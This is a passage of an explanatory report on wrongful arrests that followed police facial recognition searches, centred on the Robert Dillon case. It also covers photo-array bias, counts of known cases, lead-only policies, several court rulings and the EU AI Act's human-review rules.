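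The other scores could have changed O'Connell's view of the 93. If the next two candidates had scored 92 and 91, he could have seen that the software barely distinguished Dillon from them. The other names might have helped even more. A man with a score of 88 who lived near the restaurant would have been a better lead than Dillon, because the manager had described a regular customer. A full list would also have reminded O'Connell that the software returns innocent people, since at most one person on it could be the culprit.

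Reducing the list to one name also hid a human decision. Somebody chose Dillon from the candidates or took the one at the top. The complaint does not give his rank, so we can't tell from it whether the ranking influenced Walters. By the time the result reached O'Connell, it looked like an alert, although a search without a threshold would have put somebody first in any case.

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had forwarded a single candidate to detectives before. In 2015 one of its analysts sent them the photograph and criminal history of Willie Allen Lynch, although the software had given the match a low confidence rating. The detectives later conceded that they had not received the other candidates' photographs. The analyst testified that she did not understand how the algorithm worked. Lynch maintained that the match was false.

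The 93% is a similarity score, not the probability that Dillon was the culprit, but the word "match" makes it easy to confuse the two. Journalists misread such figures too. In a later Jacksonville case, the sheriff's office called a result an "85% match", and WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice* described it as "85 percent accuracy".

Better software might not have helped. FACES runs algorithms from Idemia, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Idemia also makes the software that had no errors in the British laboratory test, though the versions may differ. That test used mostly sharp, posed photographs, not phone pictures of a screen.

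### Why the photo array could not confirm the match

A photo array tests a witness by placing the suspect among "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. In a six-photo array, a witness who remembers nothing useful should pick the suspect no more often than any filler, so at most one time in six. The fillers protect an innocent suspect as long as he looks no more like the culprit than they do.

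A face search removes that protection. The software selected Dillon because he resembled the man in the footage, and his lawyers say the fillers were chosen because they resembled Dillon. Someone who looks roughly like Dillon will usually look less like the culprit than Dillon does. So Dillon probably looked the most like the man the manager remembered of the six, even though he was innocent.

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose a witness remembers only that the culprit had a long nose, deep-set eyes and a narrow chin. The innocent man from the face search has all three, because the software chose him for his likeness to the culprit. The five fillers match his age, build and hair, but each has only an even chance of having each of the three features, and so a one in eight chance of having them all. If the witness picks at random among the faces that have all three, and picks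 nobody if none do, the chance that she picks the look-alike is

(1 − (7/8)^6) / (6 × 1/8) ≈ 73%.

If the police had instead found an innocent suspect through a phone record, he would be no more likely than a filler to have the three features, so she would pick him only about 9% of the time (an eighth of 73%).

A guilty suspect has all three features however the police found him, so the witness picks him 73% of the time. If the police found a suspect through a phone record, the witness is eight times as likely to pick him when he is guilty as when he is innocent, so the choice is useful evidence. If they found him through a face search, the witness is equally likely to pick him whether or not he is guilty, so the choice adds nothing. In the earlier example of a gallery of a million people, the candidate had a 4% chance of being the culprit before the array, and he still has a 4% chance after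 the witness picks him. The same choice would raise the chance for a suspect found through a phone record from 4% to 25%.

A photo array can still help to clear someone whom a face search has wrongly selected if the witness has a good memory of the culprit's face. For example, if she remembers that the culprit's forehead was unmarked, she can reject a man with a scar on his. The array can also give some support to a correct match if she remembers details that played no part in the search. A weak memory is less useful because it may contain little beyond a general likeness, which the software has already selected for.

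Dillon's lawyers go further and argue that he became the closest face in the array "almost by definition". They cite no experiment, but one by Argueta and colleagues, which used arrays built from real face searches, partly supports this. With the largest gallery, students picked the top-ranked stranger about two and a half times as often as any one of the other men, though four times out of five they did not pick him. The effect could be stronger with FACES, which has about 1,600 times as many images.

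The students had also studied pictures of the culprit shortly before, while the manager was remembering an evening more than two months earlier, though she said she had seen the man several times. The officer showed her the photographs one at a time and then all six together, which let her compare them with each other and choose the closest. O'Connell described the procedure to the judge only as "sequential".

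In the warrant application, he wrote that the manager had picked "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". Dillon's resemblance to the culprit could account for both the facial recognition match and the manager's pick, but a judge could easily take them for two independent identifications.

### Automation bias or a failure to investigate

O'Connell had evidence against the match, though some of it was weaker than Dillon's lawyers suggest. The lack of a plate-reader record does not prove that Dillon stayed away, because he could have used another car or the readers could have missed his. If a visitor from Fort Myers drove his own car 90% of the time, and the readers recorded that car 80% of the time, they would record nothing in 28% of visits. Even so, the lack of a record should have made O'Connell consider Dillon's guilt much less likely.

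The manager's description was harder to reconcile with the match. She thought she recognised the man as a regular customer, and a regular customer was very unlikely to live 300 miles away. If she was wrong about that, she had no special familiarity with him, and her identification was worth much less.

O'Connell's decision to go ahead despite this evidence looks like a commission error. But the same facts fit explanations that have little to do with trusting a computer. According to Dillon, O'Connell compared the mugshot with the footage himself and was convinced. The likeness might have misled him just as badly if a colleague had seen Dillon in the street and suggested him.

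The 93% figure may also have led O'Connell to accept less similarity as a match, as the label "same person" did for the volunteers in Howard and colleagues' experiment. Those volunteers responded almost the same way when the labels came from a human. O'Connell heard the figure from a sergeant, so he may have been deferring to Walters as much as to the software.

His request for the plate data is some evidence that he did not simply stop thinking when he saw the 93%. But he apparently discounted the data when it did not fit, as the FBI examiners in the Mayfield case had discounted differences between two fingerprints.

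Much of the complaint describes ordinary detective work that O'Connell allegedly did not do. The culprit collected his food without ordering at the counter, so Dillon's lawyers believe he had ordered online or through an app. They allege that O'Connell never asked McDonald's for the order or payment records, or for older footage of its regular customer, and that he did not seek phone location data. A detective who trusts the software may see no need for these checks, but a careless or overworked detective might also skip them after an anonymous tip.

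Leaving evidence out of a warrant application is a separate matter. O'Connell had requested the plate search and made the phone call himself, so he knew about both. Automation bias might explain why he thought them unimportant, but the judge still needed to know about them.

Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing how the same detectives handle names from face searches and names from callers. If they check the callers' names more thoroughly, the computer is probably making them less careful. If they check both equally badly, hiding the score would do little good, and the department would need better supervision of all its investigations.

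### Robert Williams in Detroit and Angela Lipps in Fargo

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after much the same sequence. A face search returned the wrong man, and a witness then picked him from a photo lineup. He spent about 30 hours in detention. According to TechYes, he had been driving home from work at the time of the crime, and his lawyers called the probe image "woefully substandard". The department acknowledged "sloppy investigative work".

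Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent six months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, had her arrested in July 2025. She alleges that the police used a facial recognition result as probable cause without any corroborating evidence, McConvey (2026) reports in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Her claim is for $10 million, and the police deny wrongdoing, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026). If her account is right, the Fargo police made a plainer mistake than O'Connell, who at least looked for confirmation, though from a witness whose choice could not provide it.

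How long an innocent person stays in jail depends on whether a court grants bail, how far away the accusing police are, and how soon somebody checks the alibi. The fact that Lipps was in custody for half a year and Dillon only overnight therefore does not mean that the software made a worse mistake about her.

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office later made a similar error in its own case. After the search that produced the "85% match", its officers sought Jalil Richardson over a stolen car, and the victim picked him from a photo lineup. Dillon's lawyers say Richardson had been at work in Charlotte, North Carolina, 400 miles away. Police arrested him in March 2026, and he spent nearly three months in jail. He lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children before prosecutors dropped the charges.

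### What the count of known wrongful arrests can show

In July 2026 the ACLU counted 15 publicly known cases in which American police had wrongly arrested someone after a face search. Two more cases probably bring the total to 17. The complaint does not name Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2024, but ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) covers his case. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes what seems to be another Jacksonville case, that of a man identified only as "Nick".

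Other organisations give different counts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented cases as of March 2026. According to Futurism, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called Richardson's case the fourteenth.

The ACLU's list also mixes different kinds of system. It includes Jason Killinger, whose match came from a casino rather than a police search (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*).

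Cases can take years to become public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma in June 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026. In August 2025, Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics* put the total at 10. The ACLU has since added at least three arrests that had happened by then.

Some errors may never come to light. Several of the people on the list could show they were far from the crime. An innocent man who lived near the McDonald's and had spent that evening alone would have found it much harder to clear his name. Some defendants never learned that the police had used a face search, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 815*, which summarises a *Washington Post* investigation.

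The count also can't give an error rate without the number of arrests that followed face searches. If k is the number of known wrongful arrests, d the share of wrongful arrests that become known and n the number of arrests that followed a search, the share of those arrests that were wrongful is

k / (d × n).

No national figure exists for d or n. The table uses invented values for both, with k at 15.

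| Arrests after face searches | If every wrongful arrest is known | If one in 20 is known |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 0.2% | 4.3% |
| 70,000 | 0.02% | 0.4% |

The same 15 cases are therefore compatible with error rates that differ by a factor of 200. Changes in the count are just as hard to interpret. According to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), an AI-written summary, Detroit's searches have fallen by 91% since 2023. If no new cases emerge there, it may be because the police have become more careful or because they are searching less.

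Most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black, according to INCLO's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*. This could reflect errors in the software, whom police search for, or whose photographs are in the galleries. The list alone isn't enough to separate these causes, although the British tests showed that false positives from a face search can differ sharply by race.

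Witnesses wrongly picked the look-alike from a photo array in more than half of the 15 cases. That is a strong reason to distrust such arrays, but it doesn't show how often they mislead witnesses. When a witness rejects the look-alike, the police are less likely to arrest him, and without an arrest his case isn't counted among the 15.

### The police case for face searches

Police value face searches most when they have a picture of a suspect and no name. O'Connell was in that position after the booking photographs and the offender register had produced nothing. A lead from a search may solve a crime that would otherwise go unsolved, and a wrong one does little harm if a detective can rule the person out with a few phone calls.

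Some face searches have helped police. In 2018, police in Annapolis, Maryland, used one to identify a man who had just killed five people at the *Capital Gazette* newspaper and would not give his name. The risk to innocent people was low because police already had the gunman in custody and needed only to find out who he was.

New York's police reported that in 2019 they received 9,850 requests for searches and found 2,510 possible matches, including some in 68 murders. The searches often gave detectives a lead, but judging their benefit would require knowing how many of the 2,510 people were guilty and how many of those the police would have found anyway.

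A New York police spokesman disputed that the force had made false arrests from face matches, Biometric Update reported in August 2025. The ACLU's list includes Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested that April.

Defenders of the technology can also point out that people made wrongful identifications long before computers did. Witnesses misremember faces and callers give the wrong name, so banning face searches would leave some investigations relying on evidence that is no more reliable. A fair comparison would count wrongful arrests per crime solved with and without face searches, but neither the police figures nor the ACLU's list has the data to make it.

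The Pinellas sheriff is partly right to blame the officer. An arrest after a face search still requires a human decision, and the Federation of American Scientists calls such errors "as much human as machine". But an agency that runs searches for other forces also decides what to tell them. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office could easily have sent O'Connell the whole candidate list and a warning about the blurred probe image.

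A face search may not have been the only way to find the man in the McDonald's. If he ordered through the app, as Dillon's lawyers believe, the restaurant's records may have held his name, phone number or payment details.

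## Rules that treat a match as a lead only

The Jacksonville Beach police already had a rule against relying on a face search alone when Robert Dillon became their suspect. Rules that tell officers to treat a result as a lead, not an identification, are the most common safeguard on police face searches. Officers sometimes break these rules, but an officer who follows one can still arrest the wrong person, because the officer may treat a second look at the same two faces as confirmation.

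### What a lead-only rule leaves open

The Jacksonville Beach rule, General Order 401.14, took effect in April 2022. Its main requirement, as quoted in the amended complaint in *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), is that officers act on "the agency's own identity determination and not solely" on the search results.

An officer can make an identity determination by comparing the mugshot with the security footage and deciding that they show the same man. According to Dillon, O'Connell did this. But the software had picked Dillon because the faces looked alike, so seeing the same likeness added very little evidence that Dillon was the man in the footage. The comparison was better suited to ruling Dillon out, for example by his scar.

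Dillon's lawyers note that the order sets no standard for the quality of the probe image. They also note that it does not specify what other evidence an officer needs before showing photographs to a witness or applying for a warrant, what the officer must tell the judge about the search, or whether a supervisor must review the application. The order also covers only FACES, which may not be the system that produced Dillon's name.

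Other rules have similar gaps. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) publishes a model policy under which a search "does not by itself establish probable cause" for an arrest or a search warrant. That leaves the detective to decide what additional evidence is enough. According to the ACLU's *State of Ohio v. Qeyeon Tolbert*, a 2025 brief to an appeals court, the intelligence center that runs searches for local police in northeast Ohio has a stricter policy, under which its reports cannot serve as probable cause at all.

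Some officers don't follow the rule even when it is clear. Police policy in Florence, Kentucky, treats face recognition only as a source of leads, but Alain Vizcay Osorio alleges that a detective there had him arrested on a match alone, according to ID Tech. In Reno, the officer who arrested Jason Killinger testified in January 2026 that an arrest based on a match required corroboration and that he had none, according to a complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine also knew the right rule when asked about it afterwards.

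### Evidence that does not depend on the face

Detroit accepted stricter limits on face searches in 2024, when it settled with Robert Williams for $300,000. Its police no longer arrest people on a match alone, or on a photo lineup generated from a search, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest*. The settlement also requires police to have independent evidence linking a person to the crime before they put that person's photograph in a lineup. Indiana also forbids an arrest based only on a match followed by a lineup, according to Dillon's lawyers.

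These rules cover a case that an ordinary lead-only rule misses. O'Connell could say that he had not relied solely on the software because the restaurant manager had also picked Dillon. But her choice added little independent evidence. In Detroit or Indiana, the match and her choice together would not have been enough.

The effect of these rules depends heavily on what counts as independent evidence. One test is how likely the police would be to find the same evidence if their candidate were an innocent look-alike. A second officer's opinion that the faces match fails this test, because an innocent look-alike would probably fool that officer too. A dark jacket like the culprit's is slightly better evidence, although many people own one, and a phone record that places the candidate at the scene is much better.

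Detectives can need a great deal of such evidence to back up a lead. In the earlier example of a million-person gallery, raising the candidate's 4% chance of guilt to 50% would take evidence about 22 times as likely to exist if he were guilty as if he were innocent. American courts attach no percentage to probable cause, so the calculation can't show when an arrest becomes lawful, but it suggests that one vague similarity should not be enough.

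Under Detroit's approach, police must now find other evidence before they can ask a witness to view a lineup. If they find none, a guilty suspect may go free, even when a witness with an excellent memory might have recognised him. An innocent suspect may also lose the chance to be cleared by such a witness. The loss is smaller than it seems, however, because a choice from a lineup held without other evidence is often weak evidence.

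A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit how face matches are used in arrest warrants, ID Tech reports. A limit at that stage can protect someone before he is jailed, whereas Osorio could only sue afterwards. At least twenty American jurisdictions, including San Francisco, Boston and Vermont, have banned police face recognition, according to Dillon's lawyers. A ban prevents the errors that start with a police face search, but police also lose the correct leads those searches would produce.

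### Four court cases

American judges have reached different results partly because they were answering different questions.

| Case | Evidence besides the face search | Question for the judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Woodruff v. Oliver*, Michigan, 2025 | The victim picked Woodruff from a lineup | Did she have enough evidence for a trial? | Judgment for the detective |
| *Osorio v. Kilmer*, Kentucky, 2026 | None, according to Osorio | Should the suit end now? | The suit continues |
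| *State v. Archambault*, Minnesota, 2024 | An independent tip | Could prosecutors use the match? | Match excluded, prosecution continued |
| *State v. Tolbert*, Ohio, from 2025 | Street and shop video, and a disputed parole address | Could prosecutors use what police found in a flat? | Evidence excluded, appeal pending in June 2026 |

In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, over a carjacking. She spent ten hours in jail. Police had run petrol station video through face recognition and put her photograph in a lineup, and the victim had picked her. After prosecutors dropped the charges, she sued the detective who had prepared the warrant.

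Judge Judith Levy ended the case, the U.S. District Court's *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2025), at summary judgment in August 2025, after a hearing that April. At that stage, both sides have gathered their evidence, and a plaintiff who bears the burden of proof must show that she has enough for a jury to find in her favour. Levy found the arrest troubling and wrote that face searches "may be fundamentally unreliable", a passage that the ACLU's *State of Ohio v. Qeyeon Tolbert* (2026) quotes. But she concluded that Woodruff had not shown a lack of probable cause. The detective had not been immediately aware of anything that would have ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice.

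That reasoning depends on what the detective knew, not on whether the identification was sound. It could leave an officer who checks little in a safer legal position than one who checks more. O'Connell, for example, requested licence-plate records and so had evidence in Dillon's favour that his critics can now accuse him of withholding. Woodruff's lawyer said that investigators should have looked further, and planned to appeal.

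Osorio's suit is at an earlier stage. Police arrested him in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. When a defendant asks for a suit to be dismissed at the outset, the judge generally assumes the plaintiff's account is true and asks whether it describes a violation of the law. In November 2026 Judge Chad Meredith let the case proceed, writing that the police may not arrest someone on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

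Meredith also refused for now to grant Detective Ryan Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they have violated a clearly established right. Meredith saw good reason to believe Kilmer would not have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the evidence may yet support him.

The two rulings are compatible because Woodruff's detective had a witness, while Osorio says Kilmer had only the match. Meredith's principle therefore does not settle whether a lineup built on a match counts as corroboration, which is the question that mattered for Woodruff and matters for Dillon. Michigan and Kentucky belong to the same federal appeals circuit, so a ruling by that circuit's court on the question would bind trial judges in both states.

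In the Minnesota case, the match served only as a lead. After a burglary at a St Paul clinic in 2020, an analyst searched with a picture from the security footage and received 20 booking photos. She ruled out several people and judged by eye that Gerald Archambault was possibly the burglar. According to the order attached to the ACLU's 2025 brief, Judge Andrew Gordon found that neither the software nor this process reliably produced accurate results, and he excluded the match. He refused to dismiss the charge because an independent tip had also named Archambault.

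### The Cleveland warrant

The Ohio case concerns what the police must tell a judge about a search. In February 2024, a street camera in Cleveland recorded a man shooting another man, who later died. The gunman ran towards an apartment building. Six days later, detectives watching a live camera saw someone with the same build, hair, clothing and walk go from that area to a shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to the regional intelligence center, or fusion center.

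The center used Clearview AI, a company whose gallery holds more than 50 billion images taken from the internet. The search returned at least eight candidate photographs, and the center described Qeyeon Tolbert as a "likely match". In his application to search Tolbert's apartment, Detective Michael Legg wrote that police had "received an identification" through the center. He left out the face search, the other photographs and a printed warning that the results were only leads. Police found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit, and prosecutors charged Tolbert with murder.

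In January 2025 the trial judge excluded all the evidence found in the search. He compared the center to an anonymous informant and said that a warning of unreliability would have been a red flag for the judge who signed the warrant. Prosecutors appealed within days and told the court they had no reasonable prospect of a conviction without this evidence, The Record reported.

Judge Deena Calabrese and two colleagues reversed the order that September in *State v. Tolbert* (Calabrese, 2025). They sent the case back without approving the warrant, because the trial judge had skipped two necessary questions.

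One question was whether Legg had made a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. If so, the court must remove the false part and decide whether the rest of the application still justifies the search. Leaving something out to mislead can also count as a false statement. The other question was whether Legg had presented his own inference as a fact, which would have prevented the issuing judge from testing it. A hidden inference matters more if it is directly relevant and if the reasoning behind it is complicated.

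Prosecutors have since appealed the exclusion of the evidence again, and Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026) reported in June that the appeal was pending. The ACLU argues that the application fails without the word "identification". According to its 2025 brief, the remaining facts tied the suspect to a building with several apartments, but not to Tolbert's apartment. Prosecutors say that Legg made no false statements and had probable cause.

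Legg testified that detectives had checked the result by comparing the shop stills with other pictures of Tolbert. That check has the same weakness as O'Connell's comparison. Tolbert's address is potentially much better evidence, because the software had not selected him for where he lived. Legg wrote that Tolbert was on parole at the building the detectives were already watching.

Suppose that Tolbert had a 4% chance of being the man in the shop before anyone checked his address. Suppose also that the right man would be registered at that building half the time, and an innocent look-alike once in 100,000 times. Finding Tolbert registered there would raise the chance to more than 99%. His lawyers argue, however, that the state database did not list that apartment as his parole address.

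Even a correct match could only identify the man in the shop. The claim that he was also the gunman rested on his build, hair, clothing and walk, and on where the detectives had seen him. A judge who knew about the face search could have weighed the match and that claim separately, and might still have signed the warrant. No court has found that Tolbert was the wrong man, so the case tells us more about what police disclose than about misidentification.

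The center's warning may have made disclosure less likely. The center told investigators to verify the result, but also not to share the document outside their agency or use the results in any court filing. An officer who relies on the search and obeys that instruction gives the judge an incomplete account. A better warning would forbid officers from calling the result an identification and require them to tell the judge about the search whenever a warrant depends on it.

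Responsibility was also unclear. A police spokesperson told The Record that the center, not the police, had decided to use face recognition. Both police employees involved testified that they had never had training in it, according to Techdirt's *Ohio Judge*.

### Two reviewers under European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of a possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since Skitka's students still made many errors of this kind after learning about them.

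The article has a more specific rule for remote biometric identification, which includes searching a database for a face from a security camera but not unlocking a phone. An organisation may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This wide exception covers the fields in which a wrong match is most likely to lead to someone's detention. Article 26 still forbids police who search recorded footage from making a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the output. This rule treats a match as a lead only, but it doesn't define what other evidence is enough.

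The two checks must be separate, but the reviewers may know each other's answers. The Act's introductory text allows the person operating the system to be one of the two, so the other may already know the operator's answer. If each reviewer would wrongly accept a particular look-alike one time in ten, and their errors were independent, both would accept him one time in a hundred. If the second reviewer always copied the first, both would accept him one time in ten, the same rate as with one reviewer.

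Real reviewers would probably fall between these extremes, although in the cockpit experiments a second person made no difference. Requiring both reviewers to agree also raises the chance of missing the culprit. If each reviewer independently recognises him 80% of the time, both will recognise him 64% of the time.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027. Even without a postponement, the two-person rule would be only four months old, so it is too early for evidence from practice.

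### Treating a phone match as definitive

American immigration officers have reportedly worked under almost the opposite rule. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people in the street and search government records for their faces. In October 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, told the news site 404 Media that ICE officials had told the committee an apparent match was a "definitive" determination of someone's status. He said the officials had also told them that an officer could ignore a birth certificate showing American citizenship.

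The Department of Homeland Security has defended the app as lawful and said it deliberately uses a high matching threshold. Thompson's account is second-hand, and officers' written instructions may be more careful than it suggests.

A high threshold reduces the number of look-alikes, but even a low error rate produces many wrong matches if officers scan enough people, as with cameras that scan crowds. The department's defence also doesn't address what an officer should do when a document contradicts the match. A birth certificate may be forged or borrowed, so an officer can have good reason to check it. But if the procedure lets him ignore it altogether, he can make the same error that automation bias produces, even if he doubts the app.

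### Which errors the rules can prevent

Most of these rules take effect after the software has produced its candidates, so they don't make the list any safer to choose from.

| Rule | Look-alikes selected by the search | Influence of rank or score | Later evidence that repeats the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the result as a lead | Still on the list | Unchanged | Prevented only if the rule demands independent evidence |
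| No arrest on a match plus a lineup | Still on the list | Unchanged | Lineup alone cannot support an arrest |
| Tell the judge about the search | Still on the list | Judge can ask about it | Judge can spot it |
| Two separate reviewers | Both may accept the same one | Reduced if they see no ranks, scores or earlier answer | Not addressed |
| High threshold, match treated as definitive | Fewer returned | Officer must defer | Independent evidence may be ignored |

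Nobody has good figures on how often any of these rules prevents a wrongful arrest. The known cases show that lead-only rules can fail, but they don't show how often they do, because a wrong lead that a detective checks and drops rarely becomes public. Failures can be just as hard to see, since a defendant who never learns about a search can't complain that the police broke their rule.

A police force could learn more by recording every name a search produces, including those its detectives later reject, and why they reject them. In the earlier example of 1,000 searches, about 7% of the reviewer's leads would be wrong even if she recognised every culprit on her lists and chose someone from only 10% of the lists that did not include the culprit. If detectives followed up several hundred such leads and rejected none, they would almost certainly have failed to recognise that some of the people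 were innocent.
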